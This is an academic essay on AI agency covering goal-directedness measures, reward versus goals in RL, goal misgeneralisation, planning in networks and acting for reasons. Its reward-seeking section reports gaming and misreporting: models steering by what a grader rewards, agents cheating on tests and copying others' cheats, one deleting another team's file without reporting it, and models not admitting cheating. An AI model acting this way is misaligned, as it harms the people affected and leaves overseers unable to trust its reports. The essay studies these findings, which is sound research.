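Butlin looks for agency in a system's history, and Barandiaran and colleagues look for it in how a system keeps itself in existence. They all assume that a system either is an agent or isn't, regardless of who is studying it. Dennett starts instead from how people predict what things will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and asks what such an agent would do, given certain beliefs and desires. On this view, calling something an agent means that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take Dennett to be saying, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about which systems are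 goal-directed agents.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

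The image classifier AlexNet seems to be like the thermostat. "It wants to label photographs correctly" predicts its answers well, but so does "it outputs the name of whatever is in the photograph", which mentions no goal. A goal is most useful for prediction when there are several ways to reach it and the observer can work out which is best, which isn't the case with AlexNet.

### Comparing two descriptions

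Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. The observer considers many possible devices, each of which maps inputs to outputs, and many possible agents, each of which selects outputs to serve some goal. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. Averaging over the devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, gives $M_d$, and averaging over the agents gives $M_g$. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

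$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

They tried this in a small simulated maze with four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. An agent heads for a balloon by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower means a better fit.

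| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Switching balloons, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Switching balloons, if agents can change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
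| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

For the direct route, the gap of 6.85 between the unrounded scores gives odds of about 940 to 1 ($e^{6.85}$) in favour of an agent. A system can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent. But the two rows about switching balloons describe the same path, in which the triangle seems to head for one balloon and then turns towards another. Whether it is judged an agent depends on whether the observer thinks agents can change their minds.

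Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on the observer's computing power. Orseau and colleagues note that if shorter programs get more weight and computing time is ignored, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description, because some device programs can themselves interpret goals. If slow programs get less weight but the agent hypotheses' planning time is not counted, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising the agent hypotheses to compensate, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

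MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also build on Dennett, but they compare the goal-based prediction with random guessing rather than with a rival description. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, since it has two options), and one that moves at random scores 0. By the same calculation, a classifier that always picks the right label out of 1,000 would score about 6.9, ten times the perfect mouse's score. This doesn't make the classifier the better agent, because the maximum score grows with the number of options, and the measure doesn't check whether a description without goals would predict the answers just as well. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so AlexNet would score 0 for the goal of seeing more pandas.

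### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Under the 2022 definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

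In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left with probability 0.3. Experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and let the mouse learn of the change. If it starts going left, its direction counts as a decision. To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenters cut the causal links one at a time. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

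Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the RL training process as an agent but, in general, not the frozen policy. Butlin counts the frozen policy as an agent because of its history. In the take-or-wait problem, suppose that "take" and "wait" swap effects. A system that is still learning and exploring will come to prefer "take", while a frozen one will keep waiting and collect 1 instead of 10.

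Language models with tools complicate this, because they can adapt without retraining. If a command that used to archive files now deletes them, and the model reads this in the documentation, it may well use a different command. To that extent the model passes the test by itself, even with frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are similarly easy to test, because experimenters can tell them what has changed.

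A trained classifier fails the test, like any frozen policy. But if AlexNet's developers swapped the labels "panda" and "gibbon", training would produce a network that gave the swapped answers. In a causal model with three variables (photograph, answer and score), the answer is then a decision and the score is its goal. So under this description, a classifier together with its training is an agent.

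Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with a thermometer. If a modeller includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint counts as a decision. If they leave out the blueprint, the thermometer counts as a decision aimed at correct readings. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. But it hardly shows that the thermometer decided anything, and the same caution applies to AlexNet's answers.

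Supervised learning again differs from RL when the model includes later inputs. If DQN's moves began to lead to different screens, its training would produce a different policy, whereas AlexNet's training does not depend on what its answers lead to. Anyone who includes these variables should reach the same conclusion about each system.

### Four properties and a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments whose choice they call arbitrary. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

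An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Similarly, an engineer can draw an RL system's boundary around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice may change which policy is optimal. This argument is not very convincing by itself, because moving the boundary looks like asking about a different system. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary condition alone.

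An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables affects what counts as a decision. That finding is correct, but some choices are clearly worse than others for identifying the source of an action. If a model leaves out the thermometer's designer, for example, we cannot use it to identify the designer as the source.

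Their argument about goals is the strongest of the four. Any system with outputs behaves *as if* it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of keeping it there, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to pick out the meaningful goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, accept the mathematical point but note that a constant utility function makes no real predictions. They call something a "non-trivial" agent only if its behaviour also changes when other parts of the causal model change. This excludes the rock and the broken thermostat but doesn't settle which of the remaining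 goals is right.

Finally, an agent must adapt. A frozen policy gives different outputs for different states, but always the same output (or the same probabilities) for the same state. Abel and colleagues conclude that such a policy is adaptive in one frame and not in another. One could equally say that "adaptive" has two meanings, and that a frozen DQN is adaptive in only one of them. People who know how the DQN works can agree on whether it is adaptive in each sense.

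Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave to future work a formal definition of frames, a proof and a rule for choosing a frame. I also think the word "arbitrary" is too strong.

 Their argument shows that a verdict on agency requires some prior choice, but people can have good reasons for such a choice.

### Whether relative means unreal

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but motion is still real. A passenger on a train may be moving at 0 km/h relative to her seat and 100 km/h relative to the platform, and anyone can check either figure once the frame is specified. Kenton and colleagues' test works in much the same way. The probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate depends more on the individual observer, including which goals the observer considers. In this respect, whether a system is an agent is more like whether a plant is a weed,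 which depends on what the gardener wants to grow.

Agency has no conversion rule as general as the exact one for converting velocity between reference frames, but Jørgensen and colleagues supply part of one. They use the example of an actor-critic system, a common RL design in which one component (the actor) selects actions and another (the critic) predicts their reward. A detailed description contains two agents, because the actor pursues high predictions and the critic pursues accurate ones. A coarser description contains one agent, which pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues give formal conditions under which the coarser description is faithful to the detailed one, so the two can both be correct. Other descriptions are mistaken. Kenton and colleagues discuss one that leaves out the actor's agency, which would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system isn't trying to influence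 its reward.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse reliably goes to the cheese, its goal may be to eat this piece, to eat any cheese or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour so far may fit all three. This is a good reason to distrust very precise claims about goals, but a weaker reason to doubt that the mouse has any, because how well a model fits depends partly on the system itself, and a stone would not reach the cheese in a new maze however we modelled it.

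So a classifier can be an agent in some frame without making the word "agent" meaningless, but the frame has to include the training process and treat the score as an effect of the classifier's answer.

### Agency as a social status

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to others in particular social settings, not a property of an individual system, and that it makes no sense without accountability. Their scheme has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can evaluate the behaviour, and that the agent can have rights and duties to act. They applied this scheme to six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research and found that all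 six included control and design, but only one included any element of accountability.

They also suspect that one motive for calling products agents is that companies may be able to shift blame onto them. They use the phrase "agency washing" for the risk that companies would escape liability if the law made AI agents legal persons. As a test, they suggest asking users whether they would blame a software agent for failing, consider it truly answerable, or exchange gifts with it. They think talk of AI agents is premature to the extent that these questions sound absurd.

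This explains why companies and their critics care so much about the word, but it works less well as a definition. People can blame things by mistake, and a car that won't start would not become an agent even if a whole town blamed it. If agency depends only on whether people attribute it, it is also hard to say what is wrong with a company persuading the public to attribute it to a product. Timaite and Castelle could reply that society should refuse to do so because of who would benefit. That is a reasonable political argument, but DQN learned from the consequences of its moves regardless of what people attribute to it.

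### Beliefs, desires and inspectable causes

Another response is to look inside the system. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with reading its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as the best choices given those beliefs and a goal. This test doesn't depend on which stance an observer finds more useful for prediction.

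Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set three requirements for agency. An agent must act on beliefs and desires, its actions must follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer must be able to trace those actions causally to its internal states. They favour active inference, a framework from theoretical neurobiology in which a program has explicit probabilities for its beliefs and preferences. They contrast this with deep networks trained end to end, which don't expose beliefs and preferences in the same way.

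In their example, a program in a T-shaped maze can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, and the cue shows which arm has the cheese. Once the program enters an arm, it can't leave. The measure of agency is "empowerment", which here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions with distinguishable results. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese, so they count as one option and visiting the cue as another, which gives the program 1 bit of empowerment. After it visits the cue, all three actions have distinguishable results, so it has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Once it is in an arm, it has 0 bits.

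Empowerment is useful for describing the program's situation, but it is an odd measure of agency, since a prisoner locked in a cell is still an agent. Empowerment also depends on how the researchers divide up the program's observations, so the choice of frame still matters. In a standard version of the maze with 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, which is why Wilson and colleagues built a smaller version.

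The requirement of traceable causes is also ambiguous. If observers must be able to identify the system's beliefs and desires, a neural network could become an agent just because someone invented a better tool for inspecting it. If such states only need to cause the action, an opaque RL policy might qualify, depending on whether training has produced them.

### Choosing a frame for blame

Suppose a language model with access to a company's files deletes a customer's records while freeing up disk space. If we describe the system as the model alone, then the model selected the command. If we include the training process, the system also includes the developer who chose the rewards. If we include the installation, it includes the deployer who gave the model permission to delete files. An engineer can choose whichever description best predicts the next failure, but predictive success is not a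 reason to blame anyone. For example, the intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, predicts AlphaGo's moves very well without making AlphaGo blameworthy for a bad move.

Anyone who blames the model, the developer or the deployer therefore needs a reason for choosing one frame over another, and that reason has to concern blame. They could adapt Kenton and colleagues' test and ask who would have acted differently if they had known what the command would do. The deployer probably would have, and perhaps the developer too. The model might also pass, if a warning in its instructions would have stopped it. They could instead ask who can answer for the deletion, as Timaite and Castelle suggest, which may give a different result. The parties also have an interest in the choice, since a developer will look better if everyone treats the model alone as the agent. But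 the developer and the deployer are agents on practically any of these accounts, so anyone who prefers a frame that leaves them out needs to justify the omission.

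## Whether a trained policy has goals and acts for reasons

Anyone who wants to blame the model itself for the deleted records has to show that it had goals or reasons. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that RL researchers call every system they train an agent without first showing this, like a detective who calls a suspect "the criminal" before she has any evidence. He prefers the word "policy", which implies only that the system turns observations into probabilities of outputs. Those probabilities might come from an internal search for outputs that serve some goal the system represents, which Turner would call agentic, or from a large collection of reflexes.

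The name "agent" is no evidence either way, because textbooks already used it in 1995, long before anyone trained today's large networks by RL. Turner considers better evidence and finds most of it weak. This evidence includes the use of RL for games and robots, where the work looks like an agent's, and the fact that animals probably learn in a similar way. He tentatively thinks RL ties together abilities a language model already has and turns them towards goals, but that this should be established by experiment.

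The most substantial reply to him is that sparse reward makes goals more likely. A model that learns to predict text gets a correction at every word, which leaves little room for anything that doesn't help with the next word. An RL system may get a single reward after forty steps. It can't earn that reward reliably without learning steps that are useful only for later ones, and many different internal strategies would earn it equally well. Representing a goal is one way to coordinate such steps, so goals should be more common after RL than after text prediction. This is a reason to expect goals but doesn't prove they are there, since the Q-learning table for the take-or-wait problem gets the instrumental step right with three numbers, none of which represents a goal.

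Other replies partly support Turner. Language models learn to predict texts in which people plan, scheme and pursue goals, so a model may pick up goal pursuit before any RL. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without RL, but it has the same ideal solution as the usual RL method, so it would be surprising if only one of the two produced agents. Another reply is that a policy is just a function, and a function stored on a disk does nothing. If anything is an agent, it is the running system, which feeds observations to the policy and carries out its outputs.

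### What reward does to a policy

Turner's related claim is that reward shapes a policy without necessarily becoming its aim. The simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ directly, shows what he means. After the system takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and collects the return $G_t$, the method changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

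Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The return only scales the update. If "take" and "wait" start out equally likely, an episode of waiting (discounted return 9) produces an update nine times as large as an episode of taking (return 1). The policy receives the state as input, never the reward. Turner therefore prefers the term "reinforcement" to "reward", which suggests something the system wants.

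Turner restricts his claim to policy-gradient methods, the ones developers mostly use on language models. His description fits Q-learning less well, since every number in a Q-learning table is an estimate of future reward and the system picks the action with the highest estimate. Critics have answered that engineers design RL systems to seek reward. Engineers do intend this, but whether a system seeks reward depends on what it has learned.

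### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence comes from a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a randomly generated level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the far right during training and then moved it. Their system still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

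The developers had rewarded this actor-critic system for reaching the coin, and they then let it walk through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and passed through.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system keeps its skills in a new setting but seems to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from incompetence with the calculation that Orseau and colleagues use to compare agents and devices. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got lost when its starting point moved.

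In another of their games, the system seemed to treat a means as an end. The player collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests brings reward. The system trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

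More training of the same kind doesn't fix this. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard system that trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and still went to the right-hand end. More varied training does help. Langosco and colleagues improved results greatly by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the system to go to the coin wherever it was placed.

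*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why cases that reveal which goal a policy has learned must not be too rare in training. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in a thousand, a policy that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the achievable reward. A training method that accepts any nearly optimal policy may well accept this one. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, so that a level's rarity does not reduce its weight.

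These results show that "goal" can mean two different things. On Butlin's historical account, the system's goal is to promote its reward, so a system that runs past the coin is failing at its own goal, like a heart that pumps weakly. But to predict the system's next move, it is better to assume that its goal is to reach the right-hand end. Both usages are legitimate, but a developer who predicts a system's behaviour from its reward function alone is using the first sense when she needs the second. The experiments support Turner on reward, but they don't show that the system represents any goal, because "go right and avoid obstacles" could be a reflex.

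### When reward does become an aim

The CoinRun network had no obvious way to represent its reward, but a language model is trained on text about graders, tests and reward functions, so it could come to aim at reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in an RL run, before any safety training.

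They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented papers and news articles. The first copy learned that the automatic grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants comprehensions}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants loops})$$

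where each rate is how often that copy's programs use comprehensions instead of loops. If the first copy does so 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would score about 0, and one that sided with the leadership would score below 0.

The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. The effect went beyond coding style. Whether the late version kept a promise to a supervisor depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate example, when a late version was asked for a random odd number alongside stray text about a grader that rewards even ones, it answered 4.

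So reward need not become a policy's aim, but in this run the model increasingly took account of what it believed would earn reward. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification.

Cheating is easier to count, but it is weaker evidence of an agent's aims. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its design of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2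 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model and is not an inevitable result of RL.

A model may cheat without having any beliefs about reward. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned the habit of marking difficult software tests to be skipped. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found signs of something like imitation in experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which an agent concerned only with approval would have little reason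 to do.

Asking the models doesn't settle the question either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. To find out what a policy is pursuing, researchers need to either change its beliefs in a controlled way, as in the o3 experiment, or examine its internal workings.

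### Planning inside a model-free network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. The network learned by a model-free method over 250 million steps, without being given the game's rules or a search procedure. But it has a memory laid out like the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

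Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for each of these in turn:

1. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read the network's memory at each square and predict whether the player would later step there or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better on the memory than on the raw board, so the network had already worked out much of its future route.
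2. They watched these routes develop. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate.
3. They changed the routes. In puzzles with a short way and a long way, they added the pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short way, and a direction pattern at the start of the long way.

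The interventions worked best in the last of the network's three layers, where the player took the long way in 98.8% of attempts, against 27.8% with random patterns of similar strength. For the route of a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network therefore uses these patterns to choose its moves. The evidence that it *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which a plan changed for the better. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

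This is the sort of further information Turner asked for before calling a policy agentic. It also shows that "model-free" describes how a system learns and doesn't limit what it can learn to compute. Q-learning with a table can't plan because the table has nowhere to store a plan, but a large network trained by a similar rule might be able to.

### What general competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask whether a system could reach a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. They prove that it could not. Their theorem concerns a system that receives a goal as part of its input, where a goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. For every such goal, the system must succeed with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one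 state to another. Anyone who can observe how the system chooses can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.25 if the system can handle sequences of 10 sub-goals, and about 0.07 if it can handle 100.

The proof works by offering the system a choice of goals. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when a robot pushes it. The robot must push it $n$ times and can aim for either at most $k$ openings or more than $k$. A competent robot starts on whichever goal is more likely to succeed. The value of $k$ at which its choice changes reveals roughly how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violates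 the theorem's assumption, but the estimates still improved as the systems learned to handle longer goals.

The first theorem does not apply to systems that pursue only immediate outcomes. A second theorem shows that even a perfect system of this kind need not contain any information about how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. The first theorem also does not apply to a system with a single fixed goal, such as the Q-learner in take-or-wait. It assumes that the system can observe the whole state of its environment, which deployed language models usually can't.

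Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the system uses it to plan. One could in principle draw a street map from a taxi driver's turns without learning whether she ever pictures a map. The difference matters to whether a policy acts for reasons, because a system that acts for a reason has to *use* what it represents.

### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that model-based RL systems act for reasons. A reason for an action is a fact that counts in its favour, such as the fact that waiting leads to a prize. Model-based systems select actions by searching through such facts, so they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals. A model-free learner may be a minimal agent, but its table of learned values does not include the fact that waiting leads to a prize.

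Psychologists test for this difference with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever, and see whether it still presses the lever afterward. If the rat stops at once, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on, it was pressing out of habit.

The same test works on the take-or-wait problem. A Q-learner and a planner have both learned that "open" is worth 10, "wait" 9 and "take" 1. Each then trains only in state 2, where "open" now pays nothing, until it learns that "open" is worth 0. Both then return to state 1.

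| Stage | Q-learner's value for "wait" | Planner's value for "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Back in state 1 | 9, so it waits | 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it takes |
| After one more wait | 4.5, so it waits | |
| After two | 2.25, so it waits | |
| After three | 1.13, so it waits | |
| After four | 0.56, so it takes | |

The planner switches immediately, though it has never waited and then found the prize missing. The Q-learner has the same new information about state 2, but its value for "wait" changes only when it waits again. With a learning rate of 0.5, it makes four pointless trips.

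Some systems fall in between. One design stores values like a Q-learner but also keeps a model, which it uses to rehearse between episodes. With time to rehearse, it would lower its value for "wait" and pass the test, even though it doesn't search when it chooses. The missing prize seems to have been its reason for taking rather than waiting, since it changed its habit because of what it represented about the outcome. It is in a similar position to a person who decides on Sunday to stop buying cigarettes and walks past the shop on Monday without thinking about it.

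The philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated habits from skills and reserved the word "intelligent" for skills. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer use his work to argue that RL systems can have abilities of a kind that only agents have, because they acquire them by practice. A vase doesn't practise being fragile, and a program that follows fixed logical rules doesn't practise either. But they describe practice as *intentionally* attempting something and adjusting in response to feedback. Whether RL systems attempt anything intentionally is in dispute, so we can't count their training as practice in this full sense without first showing that they do.

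Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that Butlin requires too little for acting for reasons. The human brain constantly calculates the outcomes of small movements, such as the angle of the wrist when someone reaches for a cup, but the person doesn't notice these calculations and can't reflect on them. If calculating outcomes were enough, these small movements would be intentional actions too. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine freely and correct in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He presents these abilities as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary.

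A defender of Butlin could reply that the wrist calculation belongs to a part of a person, whereas the planner's search is how the whole system selects its action. This reply helps, but a calculation doesn't become a mind just because it isn't part of a larger one. Treating reflection as necessary also seems too strict, because a two-year-old who fetches a chair to reach the biscuits has a reason for moving the chair but probably can't consider whether it is a good one. The planner seems to act for reasons in this modest sense, which doesn't imply that it can justify what it does.

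### Profiles of agency

Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, so a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The table applies his scheme to DQN, which plays Atari games, and to a language model that can run commands.

| Dimension | What it measures | DQN | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations; at a higher level, weighing the outcomes themselves | Minimal | At least minimal |
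| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour and relying on what it has learned | Fairly high within the game | Needs a prompt, then continues alone |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low, since its world is a game | Higher, since it can change real files |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Minimal | Greater, but varies by model |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | None apparent | Disputed |

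Chai and Railton describe agency in terms of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning (including self-monitoring), learning and autonomy. They stress how these work together. Expectation combines what a system represents with what it values, and learning starts from the difference between what the system expected and what happened. Q-learning contains this whole loop, because the bracketed term in its update rule is such a difference, but it does not plan. They think a sponge larva, which can't plan either but swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, also has a low profile of agency.

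Dung treats acting for reasons separately, but Chai and Railton do not include it as a separate item among their seven capacities, and they count self-reflection as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents. They also note that people mostly set the final goals of current AI systems and the systems form only the sub-goals, whereas natural agents also revise their final goals.

A profile of a system's capacities is more informative than a yes or no, and it can show why people disagree. When people disagree about whether a language model that runs commands is an agent, those who say it is may be thinking of its efficacy, and those who say it isn't may be thinking of reflection. But a profile doesn't settle which capacities matter for a particular purpose. A hospital worried about damage will look first at efficacy, which has little to do with whether the system deserves blame.

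*Agency as a functional kind* rejects this pluralism because it takes counterfactual modelling to be the one property that explains the other typical features of agents. The results from Sokoban and from Richens and colleagues make this criterion harder to apply. A system labelled model-free may still meet it, and extracting a model from a policy doesn't show that the system itself considers what would happen if it acted differently. The Sokoban player comes closer to doing this, since it drops a route that leads nowhere and takes another.

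### Plans and intentions

Selecting an action for a reason may not amount to intending it. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that an intention is a commitment, made before detailed planning, that ends deliberation about whether to pursue a goal and turns attention to how to achieve it. For example, someone who decides on Monday to fly to Lisbon on Friday stops weighing whether to go and starts thinking about how to get to the airport.

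*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that RL challenges this view. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. A model-based learner can't first choose an end and then look for means, because the value of each option depends on how likely the available steps are to reach it. In take-or-wait, the planner learns that waiting is best by simulating the opening that follows. It settles ends and means together, so any intention it has forms at the same time as the plan. The abstract cites multi-stage choice tasks, in which people's first choices reflect both where those choices are likely to lead and what is available there.

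This is good evidence that people can decide in this way, but a laboratory choice is not much like planning a trip to Lisbon. Intentions, as Bratman describes them, commit people to plans, which is useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. The simple planner has no such commitment. It selects "wait" in state 1, then plans again from the beginning in state 2, with no memory of having planned to open.

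Other systems come closer to what Bratman describes. Some RL systems choose whole routines, such as "get a drink", and follow each one until it ends. The Sokoban player carries a route in its memory from one move to the next and extends or revises it. A language model that writes a plan in its notes at step 3 and still follows it at step 40 behaves very much as Bratman describes, especially if it reconsiders only when something goes wrong. The law has its own definitions of intent, so whether a court would find it in any of these systems is a separate question.

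### Whether intentions need understanding or consciousness

Many people will feel that this leaves out what matters most, which is understanding what one is doing and being conscious of it. They think a real intention requires both, and that a program that multiplies 0.9 by 10 has neither.

In the classic argument about understanding, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word of it. The planner also follows rules for handling symbols, but its symbols change with its world in a way that the man's don't. When the prize disappears, the planner's entry for "open" falls and its choice changes. If its designers moved the reward and gave it the new reward table, it could also use the same map to work out a new route at once. This is a very thin sort of understanding,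 since the planner has no idea what a prize is. Someone who thinks it isn't enough can name the missing ability, and researchers can then test for that too.

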